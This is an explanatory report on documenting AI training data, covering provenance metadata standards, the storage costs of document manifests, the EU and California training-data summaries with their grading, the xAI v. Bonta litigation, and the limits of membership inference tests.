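OASIS, a standards organisation, has taken over this work. OASIS's *Call for Participation* (2025) planned tags for databases, tables and columns, and a finished standard by late 2025. The schedule slipped, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a first draft, dated 7 May 2026, for comment until 12 June. The draft had passed a ballot with six votes, all from employees of Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data (Bobbitt, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, 2026). Tags for a whole table or column suit a customer database, but in a web corpus one column holds the text of every page, so a tag on that column would be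 no more detailed than a source list.

SPDX is a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a piece of software, and version 3 added a profile for datasets. Its most useful rule, set out in SPDX's *Dataset*, requires every dataset to have both a declared licence and a concluded one. The supplier states the declared licence, and whoever wrote the record settles on the concluded licence after looking into it, so if the two differ, a reader knows that somebody found a problem. ISO/IEC (2026) lists SPDX 3.0 as a draft international standard. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists changes to the dataset profile and demonstrates a tool that gathers metadata from several places and flags conflicts, for example over licensing.

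Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed records that show which tools made or edited a picture, video or other media file. Each record, which C2PA calls a manifest, is usually embedded in the file and covers only that file, not a whole corpus. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how to record the generating model, the prompt, the random seed and any reference images. A developer that collects an image with an intact credential therefore already has much of the information needed for step 5. But a credential stored in a separate file is easy to miss during collection, and plain web text rarely has one.

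The format can also fingerprint each folder of a training dataset, though a reader couldn't learn what is in the folder from its fingerprint. A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), covers permission to train on a file.

A developer should probably keep its own table with one row per document, plus a Croissant file that describes each source and delivery. It can export to SPDX if a customer asks. Waiting for a single agreed standard would be a mistake, since another one, ISO/IEC 5181 on data provenance, reached its final draft only in July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026). Fields are easy to convert between formats as long as somebody filled them in.

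### Why inherited licence labels can't be trusted

Developers rarely collect all their training data themselves. They download datasets that other people assembled, often from older datasets, and copy the licence from the hosting page. In its first audit, published in 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used for fine-tuning, back to their papers and original releases to check how reliable those pages are. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and the error rate was above 50%.

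The researchers fixed most of this by tracing the datasets back through their sources, which cut the share with no known licence to around 30%. The correct licences were often stricter than those listed on the hosting sites, so a developer that trusted those listings would tend to use data without permission.

Even when the dataset's own licence is correct, the record needs a separate licence field for each link in the chain from source material to dataset. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024) audited nearly 4,000 datasets and traced each one to its source material. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. Someone who compiles a dataset can license their own work on it, but that doesn't remove the conditions on the videos or articles it contains.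 The strictest licence in the chain usually determines what the developer may do.

The first audit is three years old, and hosting sites may have improved since. It also covered curated datasets, whose makers had written papers about them. Web crawls are likely to be worse, because most pages have no licence label.

Longpre and colleagues reported in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that data transparency was declining among models on Hugging Face. In 2025, models with public weights but without open training data overtook fully open ones for the first time. People who build on those models receive even less information about the training data.

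IBM had the same difficulty when buying data. Its staff found that public provenance information could be wrong or missing, and they sometimes had to check even complete records by hand because suppliers used the same terms differently. A developer should therefore store an inherited label as a claim, with the name of whoever made it, and keep its own conclusion in a separate field, as SPDX does.

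### Three terabytes

The row for each document can be small, because anything it shares with other documents goes in the entry for its delivery or filter.

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Web address | 100 |
| Fingerprint | 32 |
| Filter scores and decisions | 24 |
| Time of collection | 8 |
| Duplicate group | 8 |
| Link to parent document or prompt | 8 |
| Language and topic | 8 |
| Delivery number | 4 |
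| Rights and opt-out codes | 4 |
| Number of uses in each stage | 4 |
| Total | 200 |

For the 15 billion documents that Alder's developer collected, this comes to:

15,000,000,000 × 200 bytes = 3,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 3 terabytes

The manifest would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage is about $23 per terabyte per month. At that price, storing the manifest costs $69 a month, or $828 a year, and storing three copies in different places costs about $2,500 a year.

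The estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. Olmo 3's developers started from roughly 250 billion web pages before filtering. Storing a row for each page would take about 50 terabytes and cost around $14,000 a year. Prompts would add only 0.3 terabytes if 100 million synthetic documents each had their own 3,000-byte prompt, and in practice most would share a template that the developer could store once.

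### Engineering and search

Staff cost much more than storage. Every program that splits, merges or rewrites documents has to pass on their identifiers, and a mistake in one step can make the output of every later step untraceable. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, more than 3,000 times the storage bill for the manifest. Much of that work only has to be done once, and some of it pays for itself, because a developer needs the same records to find out why a model got worse.

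Published estimates of these costs are scarce. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. This estimate should not be scaled up to a large language model, because it covers accuracy and human oversight as well as documentation, and the Commission had in mind products such as software for screening job applicants.

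The OASIS charter cites a test in which IBM cleared other companies' datasets for use in 58% less time and its own in 62% less. These percentages are hard to use because IBM acknowledges in its case study that simultaneous changes to technology and procedures also contributed, and it doesn't give the hours involved. The test still suggests that good records can save a company time, though IBM helped write the standard it was testing.

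A manifest is also not much use until people can search it. Reading through 3 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes 25 minutes, which is fine for one audit but far too slow for a public lookup service. An index of the fingerprints avoids the full read and needs only about 40 bytes per document, or 0.6 terabytes in all.

Searching the text itself requires a larger index. If Alder's documents are as long as Olmo 3's, 15 billion of them would take up about 56 terabytes. At infini-gram mini's rates, the index would add 25 terabytes and take about 62 machine-days to build.

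### Keeping the text

The developer also has to keep the text if it wants to check it for benchmarks published later or answer other new questions. Storing 56 terabytes costs about $15,600 a year at the same price, or roughly $109,000 over the seven years that the music industry bodies asked for, which is a very small expense for a leading developer.

Video is more expensive to store. Ten million hours at one gigabyte per hour would take up 10,000 terabytes and cost about $2.8 million a year. A developer could reasonably move the files to slower, cheaper storage, or keep the full manifest and only a sample of the files, though the sample would rarely include the clip someone later asks about.

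Privacy law limits what a developer may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and it bars organisations from holding such data for longer than they need it. A good record makes erasure easier. When a blogger asks a developer to delete a post, the developer can use the duplicate group to find copies of the post and the forward links to find texts that other models wrote from it. Deleting these texts does not remove what a finished model has already learned from them.

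The record can be personal data too. A web address may include someone's name, and European regulators don't treat hashing as anonymisation, because anyone who has the original text can recompute its hash and find the matching row. C2PA similarly warns that prompts may contain personal details that their writers never agreed to share.

One compromise is to erase the text, address and fingerprint but keep a row with only the delivery number, deletion date and reason. Auditors could then see how many documents were missing from each delivery, but they couldn't check what had been in them. The GDPR makes an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims, so a developer in a lawsuit may have to keep some material it would otherwise delete.

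### Records as evidence

Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from keeping these records more than any of these costs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the well-catalogued LibGen books led to a $1.5 billion settlement, while the poorly labelled Books3 files did not. A row with an address, a date and an ignored opt-out signal gives plaintiffs nearly ready-made evidence.

Everalbum shows the opposite risk, since it lost its algorithms partly because it couldn't prove consent. Good records protect developers that had permission, but those that didn't have the strongest reason to keep none, because the records would be evidence against them. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a developer can decide years earlier not to record that evidence at all. Only a legal duty to keep records from the day of collection would remove that option.

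## Judging whether a published summary is informative

The EU and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, though neither requires a public record of every document. The EU rule covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Some summaries include names and links that a reader can follow up, while others contain little that a reader couldn't have guessed.

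### What the EU template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. In the first part, they identify the model and tick one of three size bands for each type of data.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
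| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle band for text is wide enough to include both Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, and a model trained on 2 billion tokens. The highest band has no upper limit.

The second part covers sources, and the detail required depends on how the developer got the data. Developers must name and link each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of that type they used. They can describe the others in general terms.

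If Alder's developer used public datasets with 10 trillion tokens of text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. If the 196,640 Books3 files that Anthropic downloaded average 150,000 tokens each, they total about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of that threshold. Alder's developer could therefore train on all of Books3 without naming it, and the novelist who found that name in Meta's report on Llama 1 would find only a general description in Alder's summary.

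For pages that the developer scraped itself, the Commission asks for the crawler's name and purpose, how it behaves, the collection period and a list of domains (website names). The list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the 1,000 cap applies once a firm has scraped more than 20,000 domains. If Alder's crawler took text from 10 million domains, Alder would have to list a million of them if it were a large developer, but only 1,000 if it were a small one.

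A developer that gets all its web text from Common Crawl can also enter that one name and list no domains, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset.

Licensed data requires the least detail. The developer ticks a box to say whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and marks which types of data they cover. It doesn't have to give the supplier, the size or the titles. For private datasets from other suppliers, it must name only those that are already publicly known.

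The Commission asks shorter questions about user data, AI-generated data and other data, such as examples written by paid workers. Developers must name the models that generated synthetic data if those models are on the market. In the last part, they describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. The Commission doesn't ask about filtering meant to make a model more capable, so a developer could use a quality filter that removes most text in a minority dialect without mentioning it.

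### Why the Commission didn't ask for more

The law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The European Commission concluded that a list of the works used would go beyond a summary. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, including the exact mix of sources and how developers select data, which is why the size bands are wide.

It requires so little information about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. This reasoning holds for a publisher that negotiated a licence. It is less convincing for a novelist whose publisher licensed its whole list without telling her, and it doesn't apply to someone studying bias, who was not a party to any of the contracts.

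The Commission hoped that several groups would use the summaries. It listed rightsholders first, followed by people concerned about their personal data, companies that want to check a model's data for diversity, researchers, and competitors who want to know whether a developer trained on another model's output. The template can't show whether test questions were in the data. Readers need to know this, but it would be unfair to criticize the template for it, because the Commission didn't list checking benchmark scores as a use.

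For domains below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular site. These answers would help many authors more than the published list, but developers don't have to give them.

### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that developers must post a high-level summary on their own websites covering twelve topics:

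1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the kinds of data
5. whether the data includes material protected by intellectual property rights or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
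9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when it was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Some of these topics go further than the EU's questions. The first has no 3% threshold, and the ninth covers every kind of cleaning, including the quality filters that the EU form leaves out. But a developer could answer the ninth with "to improve quality", which wouldn't help an investigator looking for dialects lost in cleaning.

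On other points, the EU requires more than California, which doesn't require a list of domains or the names of the models that produced synthetic data. Under either set of rules, a developer can publish a complete answer without identifying any individual book or web page.

### Reading OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. It follows the EU form.

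| Field | OpenAI's answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Highest band for text, images, audio and video | A minimum for each type |
| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026 | Later tests can't be in the first release |
| Languages | Strong English coverage, "substantial representation" of EU languages | No language's share |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | One source, without dates or amount |
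| Commercial licences | "Other", with a note on partnerships | No partner's name |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from a "diverse set of domains and contexts" | That they exist |
| Crawler | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | Which crawler a site owner should look for |
| Most relevant domains | Categories of website | No website's name |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | That conversations may be included |
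| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Three models to examine |
| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals | Neither who rated answers nor their instructions |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" four kinds of filtering | Not which ones OpenAI used |

The clearest gap is in the domain field. The Commission asks for a list of domain names and suggests a downloadable file. OpenAI instead gives categories, such as patent and research repositories, government resources, community sites and document-sharing services. Document-sharing services might interest the novelist, because people upload books to them, but she can't tell which ones to check.

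The answer on public datasets is also odd. OpenAI ticks text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, and only for text. The 3% rule applies to each type separately. If no public image dataset exceeded 3% of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each make only 99%. The same is true of audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets, or it may have left out names that the template requires, but the document doesn't show which.

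OpenAI's answers on licences and user data are also hard to interpret. The form offers "yes" and "no" for commercial licences, and OpenAI added a third box, "other". It says in a note that its partnerships "may include" access to archives, among other things. On user data, OpenAI answers that it did not train on interactions with "the AI model" but did train on data from its other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex, which people use to talk to OpenAI's models. Perhaps OpenAI took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users yet. Someone who read only the tick boxes could easily conclude that OpenAI hadn't used anybody's prompts.

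The dates also need careful reading. The stated crawl period begins in 2013, but OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Popular AI reports that its California disclosure puts the start of data collection at around 2018, so someone else presumably collected the oldest pages. For checking benchmarks, 6 August 2026 is one of the most useful facts in the document. But OpenAI adds that the disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release trained on newer data, that date could no longer rule out training on benchmarks published after it. The European Commission allows versions to share a summary only if their summaries would be identical, and requires updates every six months after further training, or sooner if the change is significant.

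### A summary with names and links

The Swiss AI Initiative used the same form to write a detailed summary for its open Apertus models. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) gave its section on public datasets full marks, which require a developer to list every large public dataset, link to each one, give its version and, if it used only part of a dataset, explain how it chose that part. The reviewers marked the follow-up questions on private, scraped and user data as not applicable, which suggests that the developers had answered "no" when asked whether they used each type.

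Apertus's summary only lists sources, but anyone can download a public dataset for free under the Commission's definition, so a reader who has a dataset's name and version can also get its content. Apertus's summary therefore differs from OpenAI's more than it appears to.

| Purpose | What OpenAI's summary can answer | What a list of linked public datasets can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a benchmark | Whether the test is newer than the data | Whether the questions are in the named datasets, after a search |
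| Auditing dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could have learned from scientific text; three models that produced synthetic data | Which dangerous documents were available before filtering |
| Investigating bias | Whether the data is multilingual | How much text each dataset has in a language or dialect |
| Paying rightsholders | Whether OpenAI used Common Crawl and its own crawler | Whether a known text is in a named dataset |

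The answers in the last column take work, and some remain incomplete because the original datasets don't show what the developer later filtered out. For example, a match between a dataset and a test question shows only that the model might have been trained on that question. The template also doesn't require separate benchmark scores for overlapping and clean questions.

Apertus was also easier to document than GPT-6 Astra because its developers used only public datasets and had no private suppliers to protect. Naming OpenAI's licensed archives would not have made them downloadable, but OpenAI could still have listed the sites it crawled and the dates of its Common Crawl collections.

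### Grading the summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for all published summaries. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then found four summaries from smaller developers and hosts, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a public summary.

They graded all five with 242 measures, each a question about one piece of information. These include 54 on general information, 46 on scraped data and 26 on public datasets. An evaluator awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one, then multiplies the result by a weight for importance. Listing all the large public datasets has a weight of 20, while giving the date the model went on the market has a weight of 1.

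The measures produce two grades. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility with how easily the intended readers can understand the document.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
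| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft received low grades because several sections were missing and it answered one question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". SpeakLeash lost marks because it referred readers to separate papers for its list of public datasets.

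Many more summaries have appeared since then. By early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80. It had graded 64 and was still working on the rest. One summary from Pleias, a developer of open models, received A+ for both transparency and usefulness. All six graded OpenAI summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. All eight of Anthropic's also received D+ for usefulness. In total, 27 of the 64 graded summaries received D+ or lower for usefulness.

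The site also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and one summary can cover several models, so some of the 46 may have one under another name. Even if so, the lab's difficulty in finding those summaries is a problem, because a novelist is unlikely to search harder than a professional team.

### What a high grade means

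Bria's grades show the limits of the method. Its summary describes an image model trained only on licensed data, the category for which the template requires the least. The section on private data scored 100% for both transparency and usefulness. Every other scored section on data sources did too, because Bria had little to disclose in them.

Suppose Alder and Birch are image models. Alder's developer licensed 40 million pictures from one agency, and Birch's licensed 40 million from another. Both developers tick "yes" for commercial licences and mark "image", so their entries are identical and equally complete. A photographer who sells through the first agency can't tell from these entries which model used her work, so they fail the test of sufficiency for her question, whatever their grade.

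This doesn't mean Bria did anything wrong. Its summary shows whether the company relies on web scraping, which may be enough for a customer worried about copyright claims. But the grade mostly measures how completely a developer filled in the form, so Bria's A for usefulness doesn't show that photographers can use the summary to claim payment.

Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 scored 0% for usefulness in its section on synthetic data, although it named the models that generated the data. The company had left out the correct field and entered the names in the next one down. Consistent formatting helps anyone comparing 80 documents, but an auditor who wants to know which models produced the data would learn more from this section than from Bria's section on private data, which received a perfect score.

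The scoring also has some technical weaknesses. One evaluator graded each summary and another checked the result, so their lack of recorded disagreements is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had scored it separately. The overall percentages also don't match the described method of averaging the section scores. For Bria's transparency, that average would be 92.5%, but the published figure is 87.0%, which may instead come from pooling all the weighted answers. Several measures also depend on whether an answer is accurate, which nobody can judge from the summary alone.

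The replication indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is much closer to a test of sufficiency, and few closed models could pass it. Blankvoort and colleagues instead set out to measure whether developers were meeting the legal duty in good faith, and their method identifies developers who aren't. Someone using the grades for oversight should first pick a question and then go to the section that might answer it.

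### Recognising an empty answer

There is a quick way to test any sentence in a summary. Replace the developer's name with a competitor's, and if the sentence would probably still be true, it gives the reader almost no information. Four kinds of answer usually fail:

- **A range that every large model falls in.** "More than 10 trillion tokens" separates GPT-6 Astra from a small research model but not from Claude Opus 5, whose summary has the same band. A figure to the nearest trillion would be more useful, although it still wouldn't identify any source.
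- **Examples without amounts.** "Reference materials, technical documentation, source code" could describe data that is 90% code or 1% code. Percentages for each category would settle it.
- **A statement of legal compliance.** OpenAI writes that it accesses private data "in compliance with applicable laws". No developer would write the opposite, and the statement doesn't identify the data.
- **"Publicly available" without a definition.** The phrase could cover an official download, a news article that anyone can read, or a pirated book on an open website. The template defines it for datasets as free and readily downloadable, and warns that this doesn't make the contents free of rights. Developers often use it more loosely for web pages.

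Words such as "may" and "including" can make an otherwise good answer uninformative. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" hash-matching, the technique Thiel used to find known abuse images in LAION-5B. That statement would be true even if OpenAI had never used hash-matching. If OpenAI had stated that it compared every image with a named database, a child-protection organisation could ask about the results.

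A short answer can be informative. "No" fully answers whether a developer trained on users' conversations, and "GPTBot" fully answers which crawler it used. Many summaries contain long descriptions of "diverse", "global" and "multi-domain" material that give less information than either answer.

### What a weak summary can still do

Even OpenAI's summary gives some readers a place to start. Someone who runs a website can look for GPTBot in the site's server logs, the records of who visited each page, and block it from future visits. A writer can check whether Common Crawl has copied her pages. Neither check proves that OpenAI trained on the text, but each narrows the search and takes little effort. Popular AI makes the same point about California's summaries, which might give an illustrator a dataset source and a collection period to look into.

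GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so a safety auditor could test GPT-6 Astra for their known faults. The auditor would have to ask OpenAI for the rest of the lineage.

A summary also puts the developer's claims on record. If OpenAI's logs recorded GPTBot crawling a site after the site had blocked it, the site's owner could compare the logs with OpenAI's claim that the crawler respects such instructions. Before these laws, a developer could avoid such comparisons by publishing nothing, as most large developers did.

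### *xAI v. Bonta* and the trade secret dispute

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, argues that even California's summary requirement is excessive. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In January 2026, xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the law that requires the summaries, against it during the case.

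xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. The first concerns property. Under US law, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI claims trade secrets in its data sources, the sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argues that forced publication would destroy the secrets without paying for them.

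Second, xAI argues that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and closely fits that interest. According to xAI, consumers care about how well a model performs, and only competitors would use details of the datasets. Third, xAI argues that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how high-level a "high-level summary" may be.

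xAI uses legal text to show how a source can be valuable. Many developers might collect rulings from the courts' own websites, while one also uses a less obvious site with different material. If that developer had to name the site, rivals could start using it the next day. This is a plausible and real drawback of naming sources, but it applies much less to naming Common Crawl, which is already well known, or to giving a size range. xAI also points out that courts have issued protective orders for AI training data in other lawsuits. Those orders restrict who can see the data, which is a good argument against publishing it but not against showing it to an auditor.

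California responds that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and should therefore face a less demanding test. Popular AI reports that the state's lawyers argue that the information helps people compare systems and judge where bias might come from, that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. LawAI notes that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias or their efforts to reduce it.

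Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less strict standard. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). But xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

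xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports, the company argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which the lower court itself considered insufficient. In its reply brief, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

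Several outside groups supported California. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that accurate information about commercial products should face only relaxed review and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly. A group of AI researchers and two nonprofits told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination.

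The researchers' point about contamination is a good answer to xAI's claim that consumers need only performance results. It is a weaker defence of AB 2013 itself, because none of the law's twelve topics covers overlap between training data and tests. A developer could address all of them accurately without revealing any contamination.

California defends the law against the trade secret claim by stressing how general the summaries can be, but a more general summary is also less useful to the consumers it is supposed to inform. xAI published a limited disclosure that it says contains no trade secrets, and it is suing because California might find that disclosure insufficient. If the court accepts the limited version, xAI loses little by complying, but the public also gains little. The dispute matters most if "sources or owners" means actual names, which would be useful to rightsholders and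 rivals for the same reason.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The decision will concern only temporary relief for xAI, not whether the law is constitutional, but its reasoning could affect other laws. LawAI warns that if the court adopted xAI's narrow view of which disclosures a state can require, that would also threaten two other AI transparency laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and possibly common disclosure rules in finance.

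## Checking that the documentation is true

xAI will write its own disclosure, however much detail the Ninth Circuit lets California demand. Developers write their own manifests as well as their narrative summaries, so a manifest with 15 billion rows can be as inaccurate as a one-paragraph summary.

Suppose Alder's developer gives an auditor a manifest. It could fail in three ways.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
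|---|---|---|
| False entry | A row records no opt-out signal for a page that had one | Comparing the row with the stored files or the website's own logs |
| Omission | The developer trained on pirated books and left them out | Testing the model for traces of the books, or reading the developer's internal messages |
| Wrong model | The manifest accurately describes an earlier version of Alder | Repeating part of the training with the listed data |

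False entries are the easiest problem to find because the auditor can check each entry against the stored files. If 300 randomly chosen rows all match, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of all rows are wrong. But matching rows don't show that the list is complete, and even a complete list could describe the training data of a different model.

### Membership inference

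Outsiders usually have only the finished model. Membership inference is a statistical attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It works, when it does, because training on a text makes a model give that text a slightly higher probability. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability it gives each token.
2. Average the logarithms of those probabilities to get one score.
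3. Adjust for how predictable the text is, since any model gives a nursery rhyme a high score. A cheap method uses how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. A better one subtracts the score from a reference model that never trained on it.
4. Score some texts that were definitely not in the training data, and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed.
5. If the disputed text exceeds the threshold, conclude that it was probably in the data.

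With a reference model, the score for a text d is:

score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

L is the average log-probability per token. The tester needs the model's weights or a service that returns token probabilities.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that average measures such as AUC don't show whether a test can identify any training texts with confidence. It recommends counting how many training texts the test catches while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand other texts.

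Many early results looked good because the training texts differed from the comparison texts in ways that could be detected without the model. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as non-training texts. A program could separate many of them just by looking for recent dates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, ran a simple word-counting program on six datasets from this research and found strong differences between the two groups in all six.

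Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter in *OLMo-Detect*. They took texts from the open training data of OLMo 2 and matched them with unused texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. When they repeated the tests without the matching, the AUC changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of web mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for one method and fell by 0.31 for another. A novelist who compares her 2015 novel with books published last month therefore can't assume that the test exaggerates.

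On the matched texts, the best of 18 methods had an AUC of only 0.68. The compression method, one of the simplest, did as well as any. The more effective methods averaged about 0.9 on GSM8K, a set of purpose-built school mathematics problems, but between 0.50 and 0.64 on web pages, academic papers, code and chat. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for detecting certain benchmarks in training data than for detecting a novel.

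*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using far more compute would make membership inference work better. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It reached 0.797 for a model that went through its data ten times, which is unusual in pretraining. For many individual texts, changing only the random seed could flip the verdict on whether the text was in the training data.

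### One document or many

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tried the test under nearly ideal conditions. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then reran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. As a reference, they used Ai2's original run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model could get such a close reference for it.

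Even so, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the documents the model was trained on once. Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, which was less than the ordinary variation between documents.

A test with those rates is even less reliable if few of the submitted texts were in the data. Suppose authors submit 100,000 books, of which Alder's developer used 200. The test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag 998 of the other 99,800. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged books would have been used.

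Repeated text is easier to detect. The test caught about 6% of scientific papers used once in training, 41% of those used four times and 79% of those used eight times. The 41% and 79% figures are rough because each comes from only about a hundred pairs. The test also did better on short, formulaic texts. With a separate threshold for each type of document, it caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

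Groups of documents give much stronger evidence. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at the 5% significance level. To test its whole list this way, a publisher would need a similar set of books that the developer definitely hadn't used, and a close reference model. When Banaei and colleagues used the public checkpoint from before midtraining as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

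Without matched books, a large collection can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. Training the model on some papers also made papers outside its training data more likely, by 0.042 on the log scale. That was nearly twice the extra gain from training on a particular paper, 0.023. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of fantasy novels might give a high score to one that was not in its training data.

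Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can know a membership inference test's false-positive rate for a commercial model, because measuring it would require training the same model without the disputed text. Comparing the text with an alternative version doesn't solve this. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites but not the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability. Similarly, a model that can summarise a book may have learned the plot from reviews.

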